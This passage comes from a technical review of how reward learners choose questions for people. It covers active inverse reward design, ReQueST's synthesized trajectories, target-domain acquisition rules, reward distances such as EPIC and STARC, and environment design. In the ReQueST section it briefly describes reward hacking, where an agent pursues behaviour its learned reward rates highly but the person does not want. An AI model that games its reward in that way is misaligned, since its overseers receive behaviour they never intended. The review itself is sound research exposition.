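Active inverse reward design supplies those questions. The learner shows Alice a few candidate reward functions and what the agent would do in training under each, and she picks the one that gives the best behaviour. The learner chooses the candidates with the standard reward-targeted rule. Even a poor candidate can be useful, because it makes the agent pick a flight it would otherwise reject.

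In the example, both candidates ignore stops. One penalises only the fare, so the agent picks the $6 flight. The other also penalises red-eyes, for instance by 4, so the agent picks the $8 flight. The question leaves out the $7 flight, which would win every comparison if it were included. Alice prefers the $8 flight because its true cost is 13, compared with 14 for the $6 flight. From this answer, the learner can infer that p is above 2.

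Before asking, the learner gave this answer a probability of 27%, so the question was expected to provide 0.84 bits of information about p. The answer provided no information about which flight to buy from the training list.

The answer is useful on later trips. Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a nonstop red-eye and a nonstop day flight that costs between $0 and $6 more, with every difference equally likely. Since p is really 3, the average losses are:

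| How the agent plans | Value of p it uses | Average loss per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Alice's final version literally | 0 | $0.75 |
| Uses the average of the values still possible | −1.5 | $0.75 |
| Plans for the worst value still possible | 6 | $0.75 |
| Uses the average after the extra answer | 4 | $0.08 |

Caution alone doesn't help here, because the literal agent buys red-eyes that Alice would pay to avoid, while the cautious agent buys day flights that cost more than they are worth to her. Asking Alice one question removes almost 90% of the loss.

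Mindermann and colleagues explain the advantage by counting the possible results a learner could get from a designer who makes no mistakes. Inverse reward design can reveal only which candidate is best, so three candidates with different behaviour allow three results. Comparing them in pairs can reveal their full order, which allows six. With ten candidates, the counts are 10 and about 3.6 million.

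Searching for the best set of candidates would be slow because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 reward functions from a pool of 100. The learner instead starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adds the one that raises the expected information most. In the experiments, this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets.

The learner can also ask a feature query, in which Alice sets the weights of one or a few features while the learner fixes the rest. With the penalty for stops fixed at zero, she might move a slider for the red-eye penalty and watch the agent's choice change from the $6 flight to the $8 flight as the slider passes 2. The learner draws conclusions only from the agent's behaviour, so it would learn the same thing from a setting of 3 as from a setting of 8, and Alice doesn't need to know her exact penalty.

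### Results in 100 new environments

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the agent chose one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the second, it moved around a 10×10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, each either "hot" (worth approaching) or "cold" (worth avoiding). The learner asked 20 questions in a single training environment. After each answer, the agent used the average of the remaining reward functions to plan in 100 test environments, which had new flights or a new arrangement of walls and objects.

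One experiment separated the benefit of small sets from the benefit of choosing them well. The learner picked sets of 2, 10 or 50 reward functions at random. These were compared with full inverse reward design, repeated 20 times, in which the designer chooses from all 10,000 candidates. Larger sets gave lower test regret at first, because they quickly revealed the best behaviour in training. But small sets overtook full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. By then, most of what the learner still had to learn was about the other behaviours, and a designer who can always choose the best behaviour gives no information about those.

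Actively chosen sets led to much lower test regret than random sets, and the advantage grew as the questions continued. Late in the process, little is still uncertain, and a random question is unlikely to address it. The paper shows regret only as curves, so readers can rank the methods more reliably than they can estimate the exact size of the advantage.

Feature queries also worked well, even with one adjustable weight. In the workshop version of the paper, Mindermann and colleagues report that asking for two weights led to about the same behaviour as asking for a choice among ten reward functions.

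The learner could infer a true reward that depended on hundreds of interactions between features, although the questions used only weighted sums. This worked only if its candidate rewards included ones with such interactions. When the candidates were wrongly limited to weighted sums, the learner became confident in its answer but still had high regret in the test environments.

These tests suited broad questions. Every flight had the same 20 features, so each weight the learner learned in training was useful in every test. The learner could also study all 20, because the training flights varied in every feature. If a feature is missing from training, as lava was, no question about training behaviour can reveal its weight. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to deal with this by choosing new environments for the designer to consider.

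Even when the features are present, one environment may not be enough. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, repeated the method on a 12×12 grid, using less computation to choose questions. The agent behaved close to optimally in new environments after about 50 questions, but the learner never fully identified the true reward.

### Harder questions for people

A program with access to the true reward answered all the questions in these experiments. Its mistakes followed the Boltzmann model, and the learner was given the program's exact β, which would not be available for a real person. Liampas adds that real designers don't have the true reward function, and that it is very hard to judge a candidate from its weights alone.

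Comparisons between poor options may be especially hard. Alice's $6 and $8 flights differ in true cost by only $1, and each is better in one respect. With rewards in dollars and β at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, she would choose the $8 flight only 62% of the time. The learner would need several such answers to be confident that p is above 2. The acquisition rule tends to avoid questions that Alice would answer almost at random, because they have little expected information, but it doesn't account for the effort of answering.

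Policy-targeted questions can be easier to answer. The maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues selects paths with very different costs, so the person usually has a clear preference. In their simulations, these questions were easier than those chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

Broad questions can be made easier too. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to compare two ways of driving and, in one version, to say which feature mattered most to their choice. In a small pilot, the estimated β for the comparisons was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. If two options' returns differ by 0.5, a person would choose correctly 94% of the time with the higher β and 69% with the lower. Basu and colleagues think β may have been higher because the learner chose pairs that differed in very few features when it also asked about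 features. The result supports the idea behind feature queries, although the pilot did not test setting weights with a slider.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, go further and ask about imagined trajectories, which may not be possible in any environment. The two trajectories in each question differ in at most two features. In one insulin-dosing task, a language model answered the questions using a written description of the goal. The learned reward's ranking of real trajectories correlated at 0.85 with the true ranking, compared with 0.27 for a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. In one traffic task, the method did worse than a reward function written directly. The paper leaves open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could never happen.

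A user study could measure the burden on Alice directly. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), participants rated from 1 to 7, after each comparison, how easy it was to choose. The same rating would show whether people find it harder to compare two rejected flights than two good ones.

We also don't know how many extra questions the broad approach requires. Mindermann and colleagues compared their learner with random questions and full inverse reward design, but not with a policy-targeted rule. They measured regret in the test environments and remaining uncertainty about the reward, not how soon the agent could choose well in training. A policy-targeted learner could have stopped after finding the best of the 100 training flights. It might have needed far fewer than 20 questions, and it would still have learned something about the 20 weights. The experiments therefore show that broad questions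 prepare an agent for new flights, but not how much worse a narrower set would have done.

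## ReQueST: asking about simulated behaviour before the agent acts

Mindermann and colleagues' learner could ask only about behaviour in its training environment, so it could not learn about features that environment lacked. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner make up situations instead. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), generates simulated behaviour and asks a person to judge it. The agent acts only after the person has finished answering.

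The ReQueST paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can divert the train to another track. If, in every training case, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other, a conductor who wants to minimise deaths will make the same choices as one who would never steer a train towards anybody. To tell them apart, the learner has to ask about a rarer case, with several people on the current track and one on the other.

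### How the learner makes up a question

The learner first needs recordings of the training environment, which Reddy and colleagues collected by having the agent act at random. From these it fits an environment model, which estimates how likely any trajectory τ is:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor covers starting states, and the others cover the dynamics. The learner then searches for the trajectory that maximises

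J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. At λ = 0, the trajectory can jump to places the agent could not reach in one step, while at λ = ∞, every step must follow the environment model.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label stands for a fixed reward. The learner trains four neural networks on all the labels so far and averages their predictions. It uses the updated networks to generate the next questions, and repeats this until the person is satisfied with the learned reward, judging by the trajectories. The agent then plans its actions using the environment model and that reward.

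### Four criteria in place of the value of information

The ideal choice for J would be the value of information, the improvement in return at deployment that the answer should bring:

VOI(τ) = E[G(π after the answer)] − G(π now)

The earlier example used this calculation to value the ratings of the cherry and the pear, but it had only two foods and one possible change. A 50-step trajectory with three possible labels per step has about 7 × 10²³ possible answers. For each one, the learner would have to retrain its reward model, find the new best policy and estimate that policy's return. Reddy and colleagues judged the exact calculation intractable. It also requires knowledge of the deployment environment, which they assume the learner lacks.

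They used four simpler criteria instead, and the learner makes up one trajectory for each in every round.

The first criterion picks out steps on which the four networks disagree, because disagreement shows that the answers so far fit several reward functions. It measures disagreement by averaging how far each network's prediction is from the group's mean. For equally weighted networks, this average equals the information gain in Zhou and Biyik's formula, so the criterion is a reward-targeted rule applied step by step.

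The second criterion favours behaviour with the highest predicted reward. It exposes behaviour that the networks rate highly but the person does not want. Pursuing such behaviour is called reward hacking. Of the four criteria, this one comes closest to asking about the current policy, because it shows the person what the agent would try to do.

The third looks for the lowest predicted reward. Ordinary behaviour includes few disasters, so the networks may have almost no unsafe examples to learn from.

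The fourth favours trajectories far from any the person has labelled, whatever their predicted reward. It is most useful early on, when the networks' predictions may agree only because none of the networks has been trained on relevant data.

### The trap in the opposite corner

In the navigation experiment, the agent moved around a 1-by-1 square with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. Training runs started in the lower-left corner. Test runs started in the upper-right corner, so the agent had to go around the trap to reach the goal. Good steps earned 1, unsafe steps −10 and neutral steps 0. A program that knew these rewards supplied the labels, and the learner began with a few labelled demonstrations that reached the goal without going near the trap.

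The trap is dominated in training, just as the workshop was for the delivery robot. Once the learner has found that the goal earns 1 per step, the highest possible reward, nothing farther away can be better. But when the agent starts from the opposite corner, the best route depends on the trap.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two learners that could ask only about real runs in the training environment. One followed the best policy for its current reward estimate, and the other took random actions. Neither was likely to encounter the trap. The agent could move at most 0.01 per step, so even 1,000 random steps at top speed would typically leave it about 0.3 from its start.

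With ReQueST, the learner classified all the unsafe states correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. The other two learners recognised none of them. Their agents ended up in the trap in 75% of test runs and never completed the task.

ReQueST corrected a second error, which the other learners never corrected. In the demonstrations, the agent moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the networks at first predicted that going farther in that direction would be even better. The first high-reward questions were therefore about the upper-right corner, and the person's labels showed that the prediction was wrong.

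Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits and a car-racing game. For digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. The racing game had no such shift, but the other learners' questions rarely showed the car leaving the road. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST achieved at least twice the final performance of the earlier approaches, although they show most results as curves and ran each experiment only three times.

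When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation and digit learners in the environments where they had trained, ReQueST did about as well as the alternatives or worse. When conditions did not change, labels from real training runs were more useful than labels for invented situations.

### Access to unvisited states and independence from the current policy

ReQueST differed from the other learners in two ways. It could ask about places the agent had not visited, and it did not limit its questions to what the current policy would do. Further comparisons in the navigation task help to separate these advantages:

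| Source of the questions | Positions the learner could ask about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current best policy | Those the agent visited | Never succeeded in the test |
| Random actions | Those the agent visited | Never succeeded in the test |
| Four criteria, λ = ∞ | Within one step of the training start | Did not learn the task |
| Random positions | The whole square | Learned the rewards, but more slowly than ReQueST |
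| Four criteria, λ = 0 | The whole square | Never entered the trap in the test |

The random-action learner ignored the current policy and still failed. ReQueST's own criteria also failed when the learner could ask only about positions near the start. Asking about random positions taught the learner about the whole square without any criterion, although Reddy and colleagues measured this by classification accuracy, not test runs. In this task, access to unvisited states made success possible, and the criteria mainly reduced the number of questions needed.

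The λ = ∞ result is an extreme case because each question in this task showed a single step from the starting corner. A realistic trajectory of about 140 steps could have crossed the square.

Random questions also work unusually well in such a small space. If a trap covers 5% of the square, the chance that 50 random positions all miss it is less than 8%. In the racing game, where random actions seldom produce an informative drive, ReQueST did much better than random sampling from the environment model.

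Reddy and colleagues then removed one criterion at a time. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty criterion hurt performance, though they did not test the high-reward criterion on its own there. In the racing game, the low-reward criterion mattered most because it supplied examples of the car leaving the road. For digits, the uncertainty criterion helped throughout, but the novelty criterion helped only at first and later produced images much like those already labelled.

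A person can also supply the situations. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a user drive the simulated car for five minutes, including some deliberately unsafe driving, and drew the questions from those drives. With the same kind of labels, this gave a higher average return than ReQueST, although the evidence for a difference between the best models was weak (p = 0.06). ReQueST took over three minutes to generate each trajectory, so its safest and highest-scoring model in the comparison required about four hours of waiting. However, a driver can stage only the dangers they think of, so this method would miss a case like red-eyes, which Alice never thought of.

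A learner with access to a simulation can still ask narrow questions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) combines simulation with a policy-targeted rule much like IDRL's. Its learner asks for comparisons of simulated runs and avoids places where the environment model is unreliable. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale, while a learner that chose the most uncertain pairs from recorded trajectories needed 642.

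That comparison changed both the source of the trajectories and the rule for choosing them, so it does not show how much each change contributed. It also did not include a deployment shift. In the trap task, a learner of this kind would have little reason to ask about the upper right once it knew where the goal was.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) takes an intermediate approach. Its planner improves a plan over several rounds, and the learner asks about simulated trajectories from all the rounds, including early, poor plans, choosing the pairs that should reveal most about the reward. In a small maze, the method reached 100% success with 60 comparisons and 30 real training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200 runs with the same number of comparisons. However, training the environment model had already taken 1,000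 runs, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's preparation, so in this maze the method saves real runs only if the same model serves several people or tasks. When the agent saw the maze only as images, the method saved runs even on a single task. It succeeded 25% of the time with 2,800 runs in total, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even with 8,300.

### What the environment model can produce

A learner can ask about a future problem only if its environment model can simulate it. The 2019 experiments barely tested this requirement, because none combined a deployment shift with a model learned only from the training environment. For navigation, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand and let the learner propose any point in the square. For digits, they trained the image generator on all ten digits, although the training environment contained only five. They learned the racing model from recordings,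 but that task had no shift.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a more demanding setting, where the agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to record data for the environment model and only 10 hours rating simulated clips, so counting only the questions would leave out most of the human effort.

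The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A conventional reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell at least 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors making the recordings. Removing every recording that contained a fall did not significantly change the agent's safety, probably because people could still mark positions near the edge as dangerous. Some dangers have no warning signs like this. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, a porcelain cup held above a stone floor is safe until the robot lets go.

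ReQueST also assumes that people would judge a real scene the same way they judge an imagined one, but imagined scenes can mislead. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a trained reward model picked the best of five robot actions 33% of the time from imagined video and 51% of the time from recorded video.

People can also help correct the environment model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze model that wrongly lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person asked which route is better might choose the impossible one, so in this method they judge which is more physically realistic. With 1,600 simulated answers, focused on places where the model was uncertain, accuracy in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. Learning a model from comparisons alone took about a million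 answers. Because the repair started from recorded states, it could correct how familiar situations unfold but would not add an object missing from the recordings.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested their car under changed conditions after training. It still drove well when they reversed the direction of the track or widened the road. Changing the colour of the grass or the road alone did little harm, but changing both caused a large drop in performance, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. They did not compare ways of choosing questions under these shifts. For changes that developers can anticipate, they suggest adding artificial variations in colour, lighting and texture to the recordings from the start.

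## Choosing questions for a known deployment domain

Developers often know something about where an agent will later work, although Reddy and colleagues assumed that the learner knows nothing about this. A team may train a robot in simulation and then move it to a real building, or ask people to compare short paragraphs because few can compare scientific articles. In both cases, the team can collect examples from the target domain, where it plans to use the reward function, even though people answer questions only about the source domain. Ellis and colleagues use the target examples to decide which source questions to ask.

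### From a measure of agreement to a question

Their rule starts with a measure f(r, r′), which is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters for the target domain. Ideally, the learner would choose questions that maximise

E[f(r, r*)]

where r* is the true reward function and r is a draw from the posterior after the last answer. The learner can't compute this because it doesn't know r*. Ellis and colleagues therefore replace r* with a second draw, r′, from the same posterior:

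E[f(r, r′)]

The posterior gives the probability that each candidate is the true reward function, so averaging over r′ accounts for uncertainty about which one is true. This works if at least one candidate predicts the person's answers about as well as the true reward function would. Once all plausible candidates agree under f, further questions add nothing, even if the candidates differ in other ways.

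Planning a whole series of questions is intractable, so the learner chooses one at a time. For each question it considers every possible answer, and would normally need a new posterior for each. Bayes' rule removes that step and gives

q* = argmax Σ E[P(y | q, r) P(y | q, r′) f(r, r′)] / P(y | q, D)

The sum runs over the answers y, and r and r′ now come from the current posterior. The numerator gives more weight to pairs in which both reward functions predict the answer. Because f does not depend on the question, the learner can compute it once for each pair and reuse it for every question. Unlike the maximum-regret rule, this rule needs no planner.

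To illustrate the calculation, suppose the delivery robot will soon move from its office building to a hospital, where it will work only at night. Its learner has time to ask the person one question in the office, and the person will answer truthfully. The learner assigns a 75% probability to the person minding noise and, independently, a 50% probability to the person minding the robot passing close to people. The hospital corridors are empty at night, so the robot's only choice there is between a short, noisy route and a long, quiet one. Let f be 1 if two reward functions favour the same route and 0 if they don't.

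A question about noise scores

0.75² / 0.75 + 0.25² / 0.25 = 1

because all the reward functions that fit the answer favour the same route. Without that question, two random draws agree about the route with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A question about closeness doesn't change this, so it scores 0.625, and the learner asks about noise. A learner that used information gain about the reward would ask about closeness, because that answer provides 1 bit of information and the answer about noise provides only 0.81.

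### Three measures of agreement

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. For answer likelihood, the learner takes a set T of pairs of target trajectories and works out which trajectory r′ favours in each pair. It then adds up the log-probabilities that a person with reward function r would give the same answers:

g(r, r′) = Σ log P(answer favoured by r′ | q, r), for q in T

f(r, r′) = g(r, r′) + g(r′, r)

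The person never has to judge the pairs in T. If they answer questions about a simulator and the team wants a reward function for a real robot, T should contain the real robot's trajectories.

The ranking measure uses a list of target trajectories. The learner gives each trajectory i a share of probability that depends on its return,

ρᵢ(r) = exp(Gᵢ) / Σ exp(Gⱼ)

and f is minus the distance between the lists ρ(r) and ρ(r′). This takes account of the size of the differences as well as the order. If r gives three trajectories returns of 2, 1 and 0, and r′ gives them 4, 2 and 0, the order is the same but the lists are 0.25 apart. If r′ reverses the order, giving returns of 0, 1 and 2, they are 0.81 apart.

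The third version is minus the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced to compare reward functions without training a policy. The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states. Whatever shaping adds to R(s, a, s′) appears in the average with the opposite sign and cancels. The second step finds the correlation c between the two corrected reward functions over a chosen set of moves, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

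D = √((1 − c) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling every reward therefore doesn't affect the EPIC distance, although it changes the ranking measure. The coverage distribution can include information about the target domain.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, even under dynamics that nobody has tested:

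regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards. K is large if the best policies for the two reward functions make moves that are rare in the coverage distribution. If they make a move that the distribution leaves out, the bound does not apply.

The standard reward-targeted rule is the special case of the general formula in which f is log P(r | D, q, y), the log-probability of r after the answer. This f ignores r′, so the second draw averages out and leaves the expected log-probability of r, which is minus the entropy of the updated posterior. Maximising it is the same as maximising I(y ; r | q, D). Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that this stretches their notation, because f now depends on the answers. With this f, the formula no longer depends on the target domain.

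Choosing the best next question one at a time, known as the greedy rule, can be worse than planning the whole series. The greedy rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement on average if a condition called adaptive submodularity holds, which means roughly that an answer helps less the more the learner already knows. Ellis and colleagues do not show that their three measures meet this condition.

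### Three transfer experiments

Ellis and colleagues compared their rule with information gain about the reward in three settings:

| Source of the questions | Target domain | What the learner had to find out | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trajectories with 15 features | The same features, 10 of them distributed differently | 15 weights | 50 |
| A Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient | A Jaco arm doing the same task | Where the person wants the spoon | 100 |
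| Comments from a veterinary forum | Comments from a philosophy forum | Weights for features such as readability, tone and relevance | 50 |

The learner aimed at the target domain did better in all three settings, on every measure Ellis and colleagues used. With the artificial trajectories, the likelihood version did best on likelihood and the ranking version did best on ranking. On the forum comments, the likelihood version eventually did best on both measures, which may be a side effect of choosing questions one at a time. They used the EPIC version only for the robot arms, because the other two settings had no individual moves to compare.

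Ellis and colleagues report in their introduction an improvement of "up to 85%" in learning rewards that transfer to new domains. The figure is not in the abstract, and they do not tie it to an experiment or a measure. It refers to performance, so it does not mean that the learner needed 85% fewer questions. It also does not mean 85% less regret, because they compared reward functions and did not report how well a policy trained on them performed.

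A program answered all the questions, and about 95% of its answers agreed with the true reward function. Even in the forum experiment, the "true preferences" were random weights that stayed the same when the topic changed from pets to philosophy. A real reader might want different things from the two kinds of writing, and then their reward function would differ between the domains.

The shift in the artificial task also does not make any of the ten altered features much more or less important on average. In the target domain, these features lie close to either −1 or 1 with equal probability, so their mean is still 0 and their variance is still about 1. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from aiming at behaviour instead of weights, and not from knowing the target domain. Running the same rule with f computed on source trajectories would separate these effects, but Ellis and colleagues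 did not report such a test.

A medical study provides some of the missing evidence. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, wanted to choose between two drugs for Parkinson's disease that affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and cognition. A simulated clinician compared pairs of outcomes. One learner chose comparisons to learn the clinician's whole preference rule. A second used the method of *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), which aims at accurate predictions for a chosen set of cases, here the target patients. A third aimed directly at the probability that each target patient's outcome on one drug would be preferable to the outcome on the other. The table shows the average squared error in that probability, multiplied by 1,000, when the drugs differed mildly:

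| Comparisons | Aimed at the whole preference rule | Aimed at predicted answers for target patients | Aimed at the treatment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 120 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

All three learners used the same model of preferences, so only the choice of comparisons differed. After 80 comparisons, the third learner's regret was about a quarter of the first's and a third of the second's. After 150, it was only slightly lower than the second's. When the two drugs had nearly identical effects, the three learners did about equally well.

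When the deployment domain is known, choosing questions for it can both reduce the number of questions needed and make the agent more robust to that particular shift. A learner with a limited number of questions must leave some of the reward function uncertain. If it tries to learn the whole function, it can use up questions on parts that don't affect decisions in the target domain. Learning more of the reward function seemed to be the way to prepare for change in the earlier cases, and that may hold when questions are unlimited.

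### When the predicted domain is wrong

In all three experiments, Ellis and colleagues gave the learner examples from the domain in which they later tested it. They did not test a learner that had prepared for the wrong domain.

Suppose the hospital in the invented example changes its plans and puts the robot on the day shift. Noise no longer matters, but the corridors are busy, so the robot has to choose between a short, crowded route and a long, empty one. Taking the wrong route costs 1 unit of reward on either shift. The average regret then depends on the one question the learner asked:

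| Question asked | Regret on the night shift | Regret on the day shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noise (aimed at the night shift) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Closeness (information gain about the reward) | 0.25 | 0 |

The question about noise is useless on the day shift. If the robot will work nights with probability p, asking about noise leaves an average regret of 0.5(1 − p), and asking about closeness leaves 0.25p. Asking about noise is therefore better only if p is above two thirds.

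The learner could include both shifts in f, weighted by their probabilities. It would then ask about noise whenever p is above 57%, but this is the wrong question when p is between 57% and 67%. At p = 60%, for example, asking about noise leaves an average regret of 0.2, while asking about closeness would leave 0.15. This happens because the formula compares two random draws, but the robot acts on its best guess. With a 75% chance that the person minds noise, two draws disagree 37.5% of the time, while the best guess is wrong only 25% of the time. Choosing by the value of information would avoid the mistake, but it requires the heavier calculation that Reddy and colleagues found intractable.

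Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that shows how a poorly chosen coverage distribution can make a bad reward function look accurate. In their maze, Mirage matched the true reward almost everywhere but gave the agent more for reaching a spot on the far side of a wall than for reaching the goal. When the coverage distribution came from random movement, Mirage was closer to the true reward, with an EPIC distance of 0.017, than a reward function learned from numerical labels, at 0.036. But an agent trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one.

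Random movement rarely reached the false goal, and an expert's route to the real goal avoided it almost entirely. When Gleave and colleagues mixed the two, the distance rose to 0.397, which revealed the problem. They recommend covering all plausible moves but leaving out impossible ones, because including those would loosen the regret bound. For a learner choosing questions, this means covering more than the single most likely version of the target domain.

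Small errors in the forecast should do less harm. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) bounds a reward model's error in a new domain by its error in the old one plus a multiple of the distance between the two. The multiple is larger if the model's scores can change sharply between similar texts. The same reasoning applies if the old domain is the one a team predicted and the new one is where its system is used. But the average error can be low even when results are poor for a minority. Giordani and colleagues warn that their method may learn less accurate preferences for groups that are rare among the target patients, which would matter if a clinic later treated more of them.

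### How the choice of measure affects the result

Which acquisition rule performs better also depends on how researchers measure success. Wilde and Alonso-Mora divide most measures for reward learning into two classes. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones, for instance by the angle between them. Reward-based measures, such as regret, are based on the reward the robot collects when it acts on the learned weights. In the earlier driving experiments by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, the maximum-regret rule did better on path error, but the reward-targeted rule did better on accuracy of the weights.

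Measures of weight accuracy and measures of reward can't reliably substitute for each other. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example of path length and smoothness, two estimates of the weights are equally close to the true weights, but one loses far more reward than the other in the first task. Across three robot tasks, the correlation between weight accuracy and reward collected averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. They also proved that if the learned weights are even slightly wrong, there is no general limit on how much reward the robot can lose.

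They describe a smaller group of predictive measures, which includes answer likelihood. These measures suit studies with real people because they require only the person's answers to some extra questions, not the true weights. However, the result depends on which extra questions the researchers choose. For example, testing Ellis and colleagues' learner on further comparisons from the veterinary forum would have revealed little about how well it predicted preferences in philosophy.

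*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) recommends reporting results for both the source and target domains. It studies strong reward models trained on a weaker model's judgements, which can improve in the source domain without improving elsewhere. One of its measures credits gains in the target domain but subtracts any loss in the source domain below the weaker model's level. This measure would suit a robot that has to keep working in the office as well as the hospital.

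One weakness of EPIC is that its first step uses random pairs of states, including moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on moves unlike those in its training data. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proposed distances that take the dynamics into account and treat two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for a STARC distance otherwise calculated in the same way. Changing how EPIC scales the rewards and measures the gap between them could reduce its correlation to 0.052.

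STARC distances depend on an environment's dynamics, which is an advantage when the deployment domain is known. Skalse and colleagues note that anyone evaluating a reward function for a new environment can use that environment's dynamics, and some versions of the distance need only samples from it. A STARC distance could therefore replace EPIC in Ellis and colleagues' formula. The learner would then choose questions to find out how policies rank in the deployment domain, and a small distance would guarantee low regret there.

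### Options to measure and options to choose between

The transductive linear bandit, which Lindner and colleagues connected to IDRL, is a simpler version of the same problem. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bartender who wants to recommend an expensive whisky. The customer tastes only affordable ones, and the bartender uses their reactions to predict which expensive whisky they would like best. The whiskies in the tasting form the set X, and those the bartender might recommend form the set Z. Each whisky has a list of features, and the customer's liking for it is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights θ.

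If z* is the best choice in Z, any method that finds it with probability at least 1 − δ needs an average number of tastings N of at least

N ≥ log(1 / 2.4δ) × min over λ of max over z of [(z* − z)ᵀ A(λ)⁻¹ (z* − z)] / [(z* − z) · θ]²

λ gives the share of tastings for each whisky in X, and A(λ) is the average of xxᵀ under those shares. The numerator is large when the tastings reveal little about the difference between z and the best choice. The denominator is small when the customer likes the two almost equally. For instance, if two expensive whiskies differ only in smokiness, and the affordable ones vary a third as much in smokiness, the bartender needs nine times as many tastings.

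Fiez and colleagues' method, RAGE, works in rounds. In each round, the learner allocates its measurements to distinguish the remaining options, then removes the clearly worse ones. The number of measurements matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. A plan fixed before any answers arrive can need more measurements by a factor as large as the number of features.

The best option to measure may be one that nobody would choose. In a standard test with X equal to Z, the two leading options are almost identical, and the most useful option to measure is a third whose true value is zero, because it has a large amount of the one feature on which the leaders differ. Alice's choice between two rejected flights was useful for a similar reason.

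RAGE is policy-targeted because it aims only to find the best option in Z, the set of deployment options. Ellis and colleagues' measures target agreement over many trajectories, which usually requires more information but also helps if the best option becomes unavailable. RAGE also assumes noisy numerical ratings. For pairwise comparisons, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that classical criteria for choosing measurements are unsuitable, and they give the first guarantee in this setting where the number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is.

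All these methods need a source domain that can reveal what matters in the target. Fiez and colleagues assume that the options in X vary in every feature direction. If none of the affordable whiskies is smoky, no number of tastings can show whether the customer would like a smoky one. Villin and colleagues ran into the same limit with demonstrations. The hospital robot's learner would too if every route in the office were equally noisy.

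## Choosing new environments to show the person

If every route in the office is equally noisy, the hospital robot's team can still find out how much noise matters to the person by changing the office. The team might block a corridor, move the machines or simulate a different building, and then see what the person does there. The learner has to work out which change would be most useful.

### The environment with the highest expected regret

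In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) give the learner a set C of environments that share one true reward function but have different dynamics. In each round the learner picks an environment from C, and an expert demonstrates the task there but never compares two options.

To score an environment e, the learner finds the policy that would do best there on its current beliefs, meaning the one with the lowest regret averaged over the posterior. It then picks the environment in which even that policy has the highest expected regret:

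e* = argmax over e in C of { min over π of E[Regret(π, r, e)] }

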